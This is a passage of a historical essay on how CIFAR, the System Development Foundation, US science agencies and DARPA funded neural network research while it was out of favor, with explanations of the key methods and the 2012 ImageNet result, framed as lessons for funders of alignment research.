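# Research funders that sustained unfashionable AI directions, and what their record implies for alignment research

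## Why neural networks fell out of favor, and why nobody could settle the question

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Nearly all leading AI systems are now built around them. But from the late 1990s until about 2012, most computer scientists considered neural networks unpromising. A few funders and company laboratories paid for the work anyway. The best known is the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which opened a program on neural networks in 2004 under the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

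Funders of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, now face much the same choice that CIFAR faced in 2004. Some alignment work concerns systems more capable than any that exist, so a funder may have to back a research direction before anyone can run the experiment that would show whether it works.

### What a neural network does

Each "neuron" is a small mathematical function that multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* gives the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. Its inputs are the brightness of every pixel, and its outputs are ten probabilities, one per digit. The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. The training program gives the network an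 image with a known answer, then strengthens the connections that push toward that answer and weakens the ones that push away from it. It repeats this for thousands or millions of examples.

The networks of the late 1950s had a single layer of adjustable weights, which limited the patterns they could recognize. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about those limits. Hinton recalls in *Neural Net Worth*, in Communications of the ACM, that the field mistook the book for a verdict on neural networks in general. Networks with several layers could in principle do much more, but nobody knew an efficient way to train them, because changing a weight in a middle layer affects the output in complicated ways.

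Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized in 1986, gets around that problem. The algorithm starts from the error E in the network's output. For every weight w in the last layer, it computes the gradient ∂E/∂w, which is how fast the error would change if that weight rose slightly. It then uses the chain rule to compute the gradients for the layer before, and so on back to the first layer. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and the process repeats. Yann LeCun, who worked under Hinton before joining Bell Labs in 1988, combined backpropagation with a design suited to images, the convolutional network, in which the same small pattern detectors scan every part of the picture. A detector that can find an edge in one corner can therefore find it anywhere, and the network has far fewer weights to learn.

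### The turn to rival methods

By the mid-1990s, banks were using LeCun's neural networks to read checks. Computer scientists of those years saw neural networks as new and exciting, according to *Between the Booms*, a *Communications of the ACM* column on the history of AI. In 2003, Microsoft researchers Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* that the networks had been extremely popular in the early 1990s but had gone out of favor over the previous five years.

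Neural networks fell out of favor partly because methods that read digits well did badly on larger and more complicated images. Many researchers concluded that training a network with many layers from random starting weights was too hard. Good alternatives had also arrived, above all the support vector machine, which came out of the same Bell Labs group as LeCun's networks. Given examples of two classes, each example described by a list of numerical features, a support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. That optimization has one best solution, and a computer can reliably find it. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights in small steps to reduce its error, and skeptics expected this to end in a poor "local minimum", where no small change reduces the error further even though much better solutions exist.

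Support vector machines also did well with a few thousand examples and needed less tinkering. Somebody usually had to design the features by hand, but this approach works quite well when data and computing power are scarce, as an engineer who used it recalls in Intel's *The Oral History of AI*.

The figures Simard and colleagues collected for MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits, show how close the two methods were. Their convolutional network misread 0.4 percent of the test digits, the best result they knew of, but they had trained it on extra images made by elastically warping the originals. With the simpler distortions earlier groups had used, the same network misread 0.6 percent, the same as the best support vector machine. A researcher in 2003 could reasonably have preferred support vector machines for their cleaner mathematics.

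LeCun disagrees. He told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast about the field's history, that networks already worked very well and that people dropped them because the theory was unsatisfactory, which he considers a plain methodological mistake. He has a point about digit recognition, but it is a narrow one. Jitendra Malik, a prominent computer vision researcher who was a skeptic at the time, recalls in *Communications of the ACM* that his colleagues regarded MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, as a toy. The networks had little success on the benchmarks those researchers cared about.

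### Rejection by conferences and journals

The most useful evidence of neural networks' standing comes from the period. Simard and colleagues report that in 2000 the organizers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, pointed out that having "neural networks" in a submission's title correlated negatively with acceptance, while "support vector machines" correlated positively. The correlation could reflect prejudice or weak papers, and Simard and colleagues give no figure for it, but it is at least a pattern across many submissions.

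Most of the evidence about individual cases comes from people's recollections. Hugo Larochelle, a doctoral student of Yoshua Bengio in Montreal in the mid-2000s, recalled in *Rogue to vogue* (Hemmadi, 2023) how his first paper on deep learning, as networks with many layers came to be called, was received. A reviewer found the ideas interesting but objected to the use of neural networks. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had adopted the name "deep learning" partly because "neural networks" invited mockery. When NIPS turned down a workshop on deep learning in 2007, they held it anyway, outside the official program, and by LeCun's account hundreds of people came.

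Stories of researchers disguising their papers come from an earlier period. MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (2015) describes work from which researchers had removed words like "neural" and "learning" to get past reviewers. LeCun came across this work as a student in the early 1980s, after *Perceptrons* and before backpropagation made the subject respectable again. The episode shows that neural networks had already fallen out of favor once, but it is not evidence about the 1990s.

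The best-documented rejection is also the latest. In 2011 LeCun's group submitted a paper to CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, on a convolutional network that labels every pixel of a photograph with the kind of object it belongs to. His description fits *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (Farabet, Couprie and colleagues, 2012), which reports record accuracy on three datasets, with 8, 33 and 170 categories, at roughly ten times the speed of competing systems. All three reviews were very negative. As LeCun remembers it, one reviewer asked why anyone would learn features that could be hardwired. In early 2012 he wrote a letter, at first published anonymously, in which he called the reviewers "clueless" and "negatively biased". He also told the program chair that he would advise his students to stop submitting to CVPR.

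Accounts of the reviewers' motives differ. LeCun thinks they mostly didn't believe that a method they had never heard of could work so well. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012, reprinted in 2017 with a new prologue), say the reviewers objected to the use of neural networks, which supposedly offered no insight into how to design a vision system. Leading conferences reject most submissions, and both accounts come from advocates of the rejected approach. But in neither account did the reviewers object that the results were poor, and ICML, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper.

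### Why no experiment could decide it

Believers in neural networks claimed, roughly, that a large enough network trained on enough examples would beat anything designed by hand. Testing that claim required a large network and a great many labeled examples, and for most of this period nobody had either.

Large neural networks had little chance to show an advantage because the available datasets were too small. A large network trained on too few examples tends to memorize them and then fail on new ones, a problem called overfitting. When LeCun arrived at Bell Labs, his colleagues had a collection of about 7,000 digit images, which seemed huge to him. As late as the 2000s, labeled image datasets typically held tens of thousands of pictures. Collecting more was slow. In 2007, Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, set out to build ImageNet, which grew to 14 million labeled pictures. She and her student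 Jia Deng calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to select and label the images. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a recently launched marketplace for small online jobs, cut that to two years.

Lack of computing power was the other obstacle. A network that LeCun described in 1998 had 60,000 adjustable weights, and the one that won over the skeptics in 2012 had 60 million. Training the later network took five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs). Manufacturers developed these chips for video games, and Nvidia opened them to general programming only in 2006. According to Understanding AI, they were hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor. Even at a hundredth of the GPUs' speed, the same training run would have taken about a year and a half, and researchers need many runs to get a design right.

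The worry that training would get stuck in local minima was serious, and nobody had a theorem to dispel it. Researchers later found, LeCun says, that training seldom gets badly stuck if the network is larger than the problem strictly requires. They learned this by building larger networks, which they could not do in 1995.

Supporters of neural networks were also wrong about important things. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio spent much of the 2000s on ways to pre-train each layer without labels, because they thought deep networks would not train otherwise. A simpler kind of neuron, the rectified linear unit, later made this step unnecessary for image recognition. Someone who believed in neural networks in 2004 therefore had no way of knowing which approach to back.

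### The 2012 ImageNet contest

A decisive test is a result that makes most skeptics change their minds about a direction. Malik had told Hinton that in computer vision this would take results on the real-world datasets that vision researchers themselves used. From 2010, an annual contest on a subset of ImageNet provided a suitable occasion. Contestants received about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories and had to label 150,000 test images. A program could make five guesses per image, and its "top-5 error" was the share of images for which none was correct. Support vector machines won in 2010 and again in 2011, with hardly any improvement.

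In 2012 Hinton and two of his students in Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a convolutional network in the ImageNet competition. It had eight layers of learned weights and was otherwise close to LeCun's designs from the 1990s. Their results and the runner-up's were as follows.

| System | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Second-best entry, using hand-designed features | 26.2% |
| One convolutional network | 18.2% |
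| Average of five similar networks | 16.4% |
| Average of seven networks, two of them first trained on all of ImageNet | 15.3% |

The last row shows the winning score. Averaging several networks and training on extra data account for some of the margin, but a single network trained without the extra data would still have won by eight percentage points.

Krizhevsky presented the work in Florence that October to a packed room. LeCun stood up afterwards and called it proof, and he remembers senior people conceding on the spot. But Malik, who was also there, writes that although everyone was impressed, people argued over whether the method would carry over to other tasks, such as finding objects within a picture, and whether other groups could reproduce it. They went back to their laboratories to check, and within a year or two the answer to both questions was clearly yes. LeCun says that CVPR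 rejected any paper that used neural networks in 2012, and any paper that didn't by 2014. He is exaggerating, but *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) also describes a rapid switch and calls the field's response admirable.

### Untestable, low-scoring or unpopular

A research direction can face three different problems, which people who retell this history often fail to distinguish when they say simply that the experts were wrong. It may be untestable, because the conditions that would reveal its advantage don't exist yet. It may be testable but score badly today. Or it may be unpopular, meaning that most reviewers and senior researchers expect it to fail or find it uninteresting, whatever its scores. More than one of these can be true at once, and for neural networks the mix changed over time.

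In 1995 researchers could not yet test the claim that mattered most, that large networks would outperform other methods given enough data. Tests of narrower claims gave mixed results, with networks performing very well on digits and poorly on complex images. Machine learning researchers turned against networks mostly in the following years, so unpopularity was not yet the main problem.

By 2004 neural networks were very unpopular. They held the record on MNIST but scored badly on the image benchmarks that vision researchers took seriously. The large-scale claim still could not be tested, because ImageNet was five years away and general-purpose GPU programming was two years away. This is the hardest of the three dates for a funder, because the skeptics had real evidence that the believers could not yet counter with their own.

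In 2010 neural networks were mostly just unpopular. ImageNet was public, its contest had begun, and there were already several partial results that should have shifted opinion somewhat before a decisive test. In 2009 two graduate students had used GPUs to narrowly beat the best existing system on a standard speech dataset, and in 2010 essentially the same network beat the state of the art in large-vocabulary speech recognition. That year a network trained with ordinary backpropagation also set a new MNIST record. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, a reply to LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, treats that record as a sign that faster hardware had mattered more than new algorithms.

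Yet nobody entered a deep network in the ImageNet contest in 2010 or 2011. LeCun says his group might have done it first if graduation schedules and other commitments hadn't got in the way. Some of the techniques in the network that won in 2012 were very recent, so an entry in 2010 might well have done worse. But by then anyone with two graphics cards and a capable student could have started testing deep networks on the free dataset.

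## CIFAR's neural computation program: what it paid for and how it was run

CIFAR committed money to neural networks in 2004, before anyone could run a convincing test of them. The sum was small, $2.5 million over the first five years (all sums are in Canadian dollars unless marked), and most of the funding for the researchers' salaries and laboratories came from elsewhere.

### A university without walls

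In 1978 John Leyerle, dean of graduate studies at the University of Toronto, began rallying support for a Canadian institute of advanced research. According to CIFAR's *Our Story*, the institute was created on paper in August 1981 and opened in 1982 under Fraser Mustard, a physician. Mustard wanted a "university without walls", in the words of an Economist article excerpted in CIFAR's *The Economist the founding of Maple Valley* (2017). Researchers would keep their university posts, and the institute would pay for them to work together across disciplines.

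CIFAR's first donors were a winery, an aerospace company and a family foundation, and the province of Ontario also contributed. The federal government has funded CIFAR continuously since 1987. It had contributed $119 million by 2017, according to an evaluation by ISED (2017), the federal department responsible for science and industry.

The institute's first program, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Society, began in 1983 and was not a neural network program. Its first senior fellow was a neurologist, and over the next decade its researchers contributed mainly to computer vision and knowledge representation, according to CIFAR's historical timeline, *It's only impossible until it's not*. Knowledge representation, the study of how to write down facts and rules that a program can reason with, belongs to the tradition that neural network researchers were arguing against.

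The same timeline wrongly places Hinton in the first cohort of 1983. Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists him at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh from 1982 to 1987 and dates his CIFAR fellowship from 1987. He told Do (2025), in *Reach 2025*, that he came to Canada partly because CIFAR offered him the fellowship, which let him do research alongside his teaching in Toronto.

It took CIFAR less courage to hire Hinton in 1987 than to back him in 2004. CIFAR's own article, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024), treats the 1987 appointment as an early bet against the field, made when skepticism was widespread and money was scarce. There was certainly some skepticism, but the backpropagation paper had come out a year earlier, and within a few years neural networks were extremely popular.

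### The gap before 2004

It is unclear exactly when the first program closed. According to the timeline, it ran for about a decade, which suggests it ended in the early or middle 1990s. But Hinton's fellowship ran until 1998, when he left for London to set up a research unit at University College. Either the fellowship outlasted the program or the program ran longer than the timeline implies.

There is no sign that CIFAR paid for neural network research between 1998 and 2004. Hinton was not a fellow in those years, although he had returned to Toronto in October 2001. CIFAR's histories mention no other program on the subject, and ISED dates CIFAR's support for its current AI network from 2004.

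CIFAR's support for neural networks lapsed for about six years between 1987 and 2017, when neural networks went out of favor. Many people believe the support was continuous, and Hinton encourages that belief a little. A slide in his *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute* credits government-funded basic research from 1987 to 2017, naming CIFAR and NSERC, Canada's natural sciences research council.

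Hinton kept publishing during the gap. In 2002 he described contrastive divergence, a faster way to train a certain kind of network. The program's best-known early result depends on this method.

### The meeting in Vancouver

In the early 2000s Hinton proposed a new program to CIFAR. Mel Silverman, who was in charge of recommending new programs to the institute, then met about 15 researchers at the Metropolitan Hotel in Vancouver. The group included computer scientists, biologists and experimental engineers.

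Silverman was a physician, with no stake in the quarrel among computer scientists. He told a reporter about twelve years later that his profession tends to question authority. He had noticed that the group went quiet and listened when Hinton spoke. He also liked the scale of the problem and the group's willingness to risk their reputations to work on it. As he remembers it, one of them said they were "kind of weird", and that if CIFAR wanted a high-risk group, this was it.

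Silverman was judging the people and the question, not whether neural networks would work, which he was in no position to assess. He was also speaking after the program had become famous, and someone whose similar hunch had failed would probably not have been interviewed.

Silverman could not approve the program alone. According to ISED's 2017 description of CIFAR's governance, the board of directors approves programs, and a Research Council drawn from the senior ranks of universities advises the president on them. If the same arrangement held in 2004, Silverman's role was to bring an unpopular group to the board with a recommendation in its favor.

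Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the computer vision researcher David Fleet and others put forward the formal proposal. Sandusky quotes its aims. The first was "to fully realize how the brain learns and interprets visual information", and the second was to use the findings to build machines that learn in ways similar to humans. The program's title, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, covered both.

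The weakness of such a broad aim was that nobody could have said after five years whether the group was on course to meet it. But the breadth also gave the program more than one way to be useful. If neural networks had kept scoring badly on photographs, the work on human and animal vision might still have been worth funding. The part of the aim about the brain remains open more than twenty years later. CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*, the page of the renamed program, still lists understanding how brains learn as one of its two main purposes.

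Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Max Welling joined early. Ng later became one of the field's best-known teachers, and Welling worked with Hinton on probabilistic models. The Canadian members included Richard Zemel, Brendan Frey and Nando de Freitas. CIFAR's pages name the members who later became prominent, so the pages are a poor guide to how strong the group looked in 2004.

### How much it cost

Sources give two figures for the program's budget, and they don't obviously agree. Hemmadi reports a commitment of $2.5 million over five years, starting in 2004. The figure usually given alongside Silverman's story is about $10 million over ten years.

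Both figures can be correct if the second five years cost about $7.5 million, three times as much as the first five. That is plausible, because CIFAR renewed the program in 2008 and could have enlarged it then. A later ISED evaluation puts CIFAR's core budget at about $21 million a year, or an average of $1.5 million for each of the 14 programs it ran in 2017, including training, outreach and administration. Spending $7.5 million over five years, also $1.5 million a year, would therefore have been ordinary for an established program by CIFAR's later standards. Alternatively, only the larger figure may include overheads.

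The amount per member also depends on the number of members, which changed over time. About 15 people met Silverman. Later, CIFAR programs typically had 30 to 40 members, according to *Global Scholar Awards for New Investigators*, a notice sent to neuroscientists. The renamed program now lists 25 fellows and directors, in addition to its advisers and early-career scholars. The table divides each budget by 15 and by 30.

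| Budget | Per year | Per member, if 15 | Per member, if 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five years: $2.5 million | $500,000 | $33,000 | $17,000 |
| Ten-year average: $10 million in total | $1,000,000 | $67,000 | $33,000 |
| Implied second five years: $7.5 million | $1,500,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

If the group grew from 15 members to 30, spending rose from roughly $33,000 per member per year to roughly $50,000. Members received less than that in cash, because the total also covered meetings and travel. For comparison, CIFAR later offered early-career researchers awards of $50,000 a year for two years.

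The program's entire ten-year budget was small compared with what companies soon paid for the results. In 2013 Google reportedly paid US$44 million for a startup made up of Hinton and two of his students.

### What the money bought

According to ISED, members of CIFAR's programs stay at their home universities and receive money to help with their research and to take part in the network. CIFAR arranges two or three meetings a year, to which each program can invite outside guests, and offers members further money for risky joint projects. Students and postdoctoral researchers can attend some of the meetings and visit other members' laboratories. A program runs for at least five years before outside reviewers decide whether to recommend renewal.

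A few tens of thousands of dollars a year could pay for some of a professor's time or part of a student's costs, but not for a laboratory. Universities paid the members' salaries, and NSERC and other funders paid for most of the research. ISED's evaluators concluded that it was difficult to attribute results to CIFAR, because most projects it supported had several funders and members often did the relevant work in their main, separately funded jobs.

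The regular meetings are therefore the most distinctive thing CIFAR bought. In a survey of fellows across all CIFAR's programs for a 2015 evaluation, 66.5 percent said that the frequency of contact with other members had greatly helped their main achievements. Members also reported major changes in the direction of their research, and 94 percent said the quality of discussion at meetings had influenced these changes. The respondents were funded by CIFAR and answered about a decade after the neural computation program began, so their opinions are weak evidence about what happened in 2005. Even so, they credited the meetings and the caliber of their colleagues rather than the money.

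The program also ran a summer school. Sandusky reports that the first one, in Toronto in 2005, lasted a week and took 28 participants, chosen by competition. Hinton modeled it on an earlier school for neural network researchers that he had led in San Diego. Hemmadi's interviewees remember about 15 people in a small conference room, with tutorials by professors, talks by students and coding sessions in the afternoon. The higher number seems more likely, since the surviving schedules list talks by 17 students in 2006 and 21 shorter talks in 2007.

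The schedules also show what the members were teaching one another. The first lectures in 2005 were about probabilistic models, with neural networks as one example, according to the University of Toronto's *CIAR 2005 Summer School Lectures* (2005). (CIAR was the institute's abbreviation until 2006.)

A year later, the program of the University of Toronto's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2006) opened with a day of lectures by Hinton on learning layers of features, including a new method for training deep networks. LeCun followed with a lecture titled "Deep Learning for Generic Object Recognition". The student speakers included Ruslan Salakhutdinov from Hinton's group, Hugo Larochelle from Bengio's, and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, a co-author of LeCun's. Salakhutdinov presented work that he and Hinton had published in *Science* less than three weeks before, so students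 from three cities could question him about the method.

Even so, the program drew researchers who weren't committed to neural networks. Six of the 21 shorter talks listed for the University of Toronto's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007) have neural networks, deep architectures or Boltzmann machines (a kind of neural network) in their titles. The others include talks on house prices, off-road robots and how a macaque's visual cortex responds to motion. Ilya Sutskever, who helped win the ImageNet contest in 2012, spoke about modeling sequences.

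Larochelle told Hemmadi that meeting so many people in the field was very useful to him as a junior researcher. The school has continued under other names, and more than 2,700 people have attended it.

### Funding a community

The neural computation program funded a community instead of projects. In this approach, a funder picks a group of researchers who share a question, gives each a modest sum, and pays for the group to meet regularly over several years. The members decide what to work on and can change their minds, whereas a project grant pays for work the researcher has described in advance.

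A fellowship also leaves the choice of work to the researcher, but it supports one person. CIFAR's support for Hinton between 1987 and 1998 came close to this, because he worked on neural networks in a program mostly about other things. When he moved to London, CIFAR's support for neural networks apparently stopped. The 2004 program depended less on one person, because Bengio in Montreal and LeCun in New York also belonged to it. Hinton stepped down as its leader after about ten years. CIFAR first extended the program in 2008 and has renewed it three times since. CIFAR (2025) announced the most recent renewal, for a fifth term.

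A research center employs people and gives them a place to work. The Vector Institute, which Hinton helped found in Toronto in 2017, shows the difference in scale. According to Hinton's slides, it started with about $190 million from the Ontario and federal governments and from industry. It planned to hire research scientists, pay all or part of the salaries of more professors, support many more graduate students and rent space. A center can employ people who would otherwise have no job in the field. It is also much harder to close, because people's livelihoods depend on it.

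CIFAR's approach was cheap because others had already paid for the expensive parts. In 2004 the leading members had professorships, students and some grant money. They lacked regular contact with people who took their work seriously, and $500,000 a year can pay for a good deal of it. The same sum would have done much less for a research direction whose supporters had no academic posts.

### From layer-by-layer training to speech recognition

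The program soon produced its first important result, a new way of training deep networks. In 2005 Hinton met Salakhutdinov, a former student then working at a bank, on a Toronto street and invited him to his office to see it. Salakhutdinov left banking for a doctorate. Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published the method in 2006, and Hinton and Salakhutdinov's paper in *Science* followed that July.

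The idea was to train a deep network one layer at a time and without labels. The building block is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small network with a layer of visible units *v*, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units *h*. A weight *w* connects each visible unit to each hidden one. The network assigns every combination of visible and hidden values an energy:

E(v, h) = −Σ aᵢvᵢ − Σ bⱼhⱼ − Σ vᵢwᵢⱼhⱼ

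Here *a* and *b* are adjustable biases, which make individual units more or less likely to be active. The probability of a combination is proportional to e^(−E), so low-energy combinations are more likely. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives high probability to data like the examples.

Doing this exactly would mean averaging over every combination that the network could produce, which takes far too long for a network of useful size. Contrastive divergence, Hinton's method from 2002, replaces that average with a quick approximation. The program sets the visible units to a real example, computes the hidden units, and then uses the hidden units to reconstruct the example. Each weight changes by

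Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩reconstruction)

where ε is a small step size and the angle brackets mean an average over examples. A connection grows stronger if its two units are active together more often with real data than with the reconstructions, and weaker in the opposite case. Once the real examples and the reconstructions produce the same averages, the weights stop changing.

After the first layer has learned, its hidden units serve as the data for a second restricted Boltzmann machine, and the process repeats for each further layer. The researcher adds labels only at the end, then adjusts the whole stack with backpropagation. Backpropagation therefore starts from weights that already describe regularities in the data instead of from random values. The method also suited a period when labeled examples were scarce and unlabeled ones were plentiful.

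This result directly countered the skeptics' objection that deep networks would not train, and CIFAR had it two years before the first renewal. It was weaker evidence than it seemed, because image recognition later turned out not to need this first stage.

The 2009 speech recognition result grew out of the same work. George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, two Toronto students, used the stacked networks of 2006 to beat the best existing system on a standard speech dataset. They published a full account with Hinton in 2012 as *Acoustic Modeling using Deep Belief Networks*. Hinton's slides list two further breakthroughs from members' universities, image classification in Toronto in 2012 and machine translation in Montreal in 2014.

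CIFAR has sometimes claimed more than this. Its timeline lists Google's use of convolutional networks in 2010 to blur faces and license plates in Street View, and CIFAR credits the method there to "CIFAR researcher Yann LeCun". But LeCun had developed them at Bell Labs many years before the program existed. CIFAR has a better claim to the layer-by-layer work, since Hinton did it while leading the program and the program's members took it up at once. That work also builds on a method he had published before the program began, though.

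### The CIFAR-10 dataset

The dataset that carries CIFAR's name was a by-product of student research. Groups at MIT and New York University had collected 80 million tiny color pictures from the web by searching for English nouns. They labeled each picture with the noun they had searched for, so many labels were wrong. In 2009 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues in Toronto made a clean subset for experiments with networks of several layers.

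CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats, frogs and trucks. Each class has 5,000 pictures for training and 1,000 for testing. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), which used the dataset, reports that each picture had to show one dominant object from its class that a person could easily identify. The objects appear at any angle and size. A related dataset, CIFAR-100, has a hundred classes.

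The pictures in CIFAR-10 measure only 32 by 32 pixels. With three color values per pixel, the dataset comes to about 184 million numbers, few enough for an ordinary computer to handle. Researchers could test many designs on photographs of real objects, which are harder than handwritten digits, without the computing power that ImageNet required. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) mentions an early experiment in which researchers trained a two-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 using a single consumer graphics chip.

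Ten years after its release, CIFAR-10 was still among the most widely used datasets in machine learning, according to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). The most detailed study of its influence is by Aldo Geuna of the University of Turin and two colleagues, who combined interviews, a survey and an analysis of citations. *Impact of the CIFAR Datasets on the development of deep learning*, by Sacchetti, summarizes the findings from a 2023 seminar. Interviewees saw CIFAR-10 as a bridge between MNIST and ImageNet. In the survey, 76 percent of respondents called the CIFAR datasets important for deep learning and computer vision, and over 40 percent called them extremely important. Nine in ten said free availability was a crucial reason for choosing CIFAR-10. Many had encountered it in graduate courses, where teachers still use it.

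In the citation analysis, CIFAR-10 drew on average more than twice as many citations as other datasets, and the effect was clearest in its early years. The evidence that it continued to influence research was weaker, and was also weaker than the same evidence for ImageNet.

Geuna is a CIFAR fellow, and people who answer a survey about a dataset have usually found it useful. The citation counts don't have that problem, but they don't show how much of the effect to credit to the institute, because a free, clean and conveniently small set of photographs would probably have attracted users under any name.

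## Other funders: foundations, research councils and the military

CIFAR's money covered meetings and part of its members' time. Foundations, research councils and military agencies in several countries paid for most of the research. Most of these funders thought neural networks might help them get something else they wanted, such as a theory of how people read or a robot that could find its way through a wood, and few set out to keep neural network research going.

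### The System Development Foundation

One night in the 1980s, a stranger who had been reading Hinton's papers phoned him. The man wanted to fund speculative research, particularly work that "either won't work or, if it does work, won't work for a long time". Hinton received $350,000 (US dollars, like the other American sums below). The story comes from a profile in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, which readers quoted and argued over in Slashdot's *The Believers* (2015).

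Charles Smith, the caller in the profile, worked for the System Development Foundation, though the profile has him say "Corporation". A Slashdot reader who knew Smith pointed out the error, and the archive guide to Stanford University Libraries' *System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.) Records* supports the correction. Smith ran the foundation's grant program from 1981 to 1984, so he probably made the call in those years.

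The foundation's money came indirectly from the US Air Force. In the 1950s the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute, built computer simulations for training air-traffic controllers, and the Air Force paid it to develop them further. RAND spun off the work in 1956 as the System Development Corporation, also a nonprofit. The Air Force gave the corporation contracts without competitive bidding until 1966. The trustees then decided to turn it into a business, and officials objected that taxpayers had in effect paid to start it.

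The 1969 compromise split the organization in two. The old nonprofit renamed itself the System Development Foundation and handed its operations to a new company in return for a controlling stake. It promised the Treasury $4 million, half the company's estimated value. Anything else it made from selling the shares would go to research in its old fields.

The foundation took eleven years to sell its shares. The first public offering was due the day after President Nixon announced he would resume bombing Hanoi. The stock market fell, and the foundation called off the offering. Two later attempts also failed. The computer maker Burroughs bought the company in December 1980, which brought the foundation more than $60 million, according to Library Systems Newsletter's *Systems Development Foundation expands assets* (1982). If the first offering had gone through, the foundation would probably have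 had less money to give, and would have started giving it away before Hinton finished his doctorate.

The trustees wanted to complement other funders and favored important projects that seemed unlikely to get money elsewhere. Hinton's subject also clearly fit their guidelines, which covered computer models of how brains and machines process information. One of their eight areas was "non-Von Neumann computation", meaning computers that do not fetch and carry out instructions one after another.

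The foundation was less reckless than Smith's remark on the phone suggests. He could seek out a researcher and help him write a good proposal, but he then sent it to outside experts. The trustees found the proposals too technical to judge, and at the end of 1982 they decided to rely on the experts' recommendations. Smith therefore still needed specialists who would back an unpopular idea.

Hinton's grant was about 1 percent of the foundation's total. The foundation spent over $11 million in its first year and committed $25 million over the next five, according to SNAC's archive directory entry, *System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.)*. Other funders were already paying for closely related work, so it seems unlikely that the field would have died without Smith's call, although the person who posted the profile on Slashdot thought it could have.

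### Psychology grants from Sloan, the NSF and the Navy

In the late 1970s David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two psychologists at the University of California, San Diego, each won a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research. They were studying how context affects reading. People recognize a letter faster in a word than in a string of random letters. The leading theories treated the mind as a program that applies rules to symbols. In those models a reader had to identify each letter before looking up the word, so the word could not help the reader identify its letters. Rumelhart and McClelland built a small neural network in which the word did help. The network's results resembled those of experiments on people, according to Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* (2024).

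Around the same time, Don Norman, the senior scientist in Rumelhart's laboratory, obtained money from the Sloan Foundation to bring together young researchers from several disciplines, including Hinton. Hinton had left academia after his thesis, and San Diego at first turned him down. The university called back with an offer within two hours of his accepting another job, he told the Golden Goose Award, an American prize for publicly funded research that proved unexpectedly useful.

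The three men led what became the Parallel Distributed Processing group. Its two-volume book came out in 1986, the same year as the backpropagation paper. By then the Office of Naval Research (ONR) and a private foundation were also supporting the group. The foundation was probably Smith's System Development Foundation, since the backpropagation paper's acknowledgements include it alongside the ONR.

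Neither the NSF nor the ONR expected this work to produce AI. McClelland didn't either, and says he never thought about building one. The Navy was broadly interested in how minds and brains work. A program book from the ONR's Cognitive and Neural Sciences Division has sections on computation in large neural networks, decision making, marine mammals and behavioral immunology.

Psychologists also had an advantage over computer scientists when they asked for money, because they could test their ideas on small networks. In 1980, anyone with a modest computer could test whether a small network responded to letters the way people do, so a psychology funder could see results within a few years. Nobody could yet test whether a very large network would beat other programs at recognizing photographs.

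The Golden Goose Award exists to celebrate federal spending, so it presents these grants as leading directly to modern AI. But its own history is less straightforward, since Hinton recalls that the group expected backpropagation to solve everything and was puzzled when it didn't.

The NSF also employed Paul Werbos, who had worked out a form of backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis. As a program officer, he could choose or recommend grants partly on his own judgment. NSF records list him as the officer for a $178,511 grant, running from 1988 to 1992, on how the cerebral cortex learns. According to its abstract, the learning algorithms then popular with engineers were not powerful enough to explain what the cortex does. Those algorithms presumably included backpropagation. If so, Werbos was funding researchers who thought his own idea was inadequate for explaining the cortex.

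One grant is weak evidence of how much difference Werbos made, and he was not the only National Science Foundation officer through whom researchers could get funding. In 1988 the foundation's mathematics division funded a theoretical study of large, densely connected networks through Michael Steuerwalt.

### DARPA's study and what followed

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, took up neural networks when they were fashionable. In the summer of 1987, about 2,000 people attended a neural network conference in San Diego. DARPA asked for short papers on possible research topics and received almost 300. Jasper Lupo, the DARPA official in charge, writes in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) that some people saw the start of a new era in computing and others saw old promises repackaged. Europe and Japan were promoting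 national programs, and Lupo commissioned the study to find out whether the United States should have one too.

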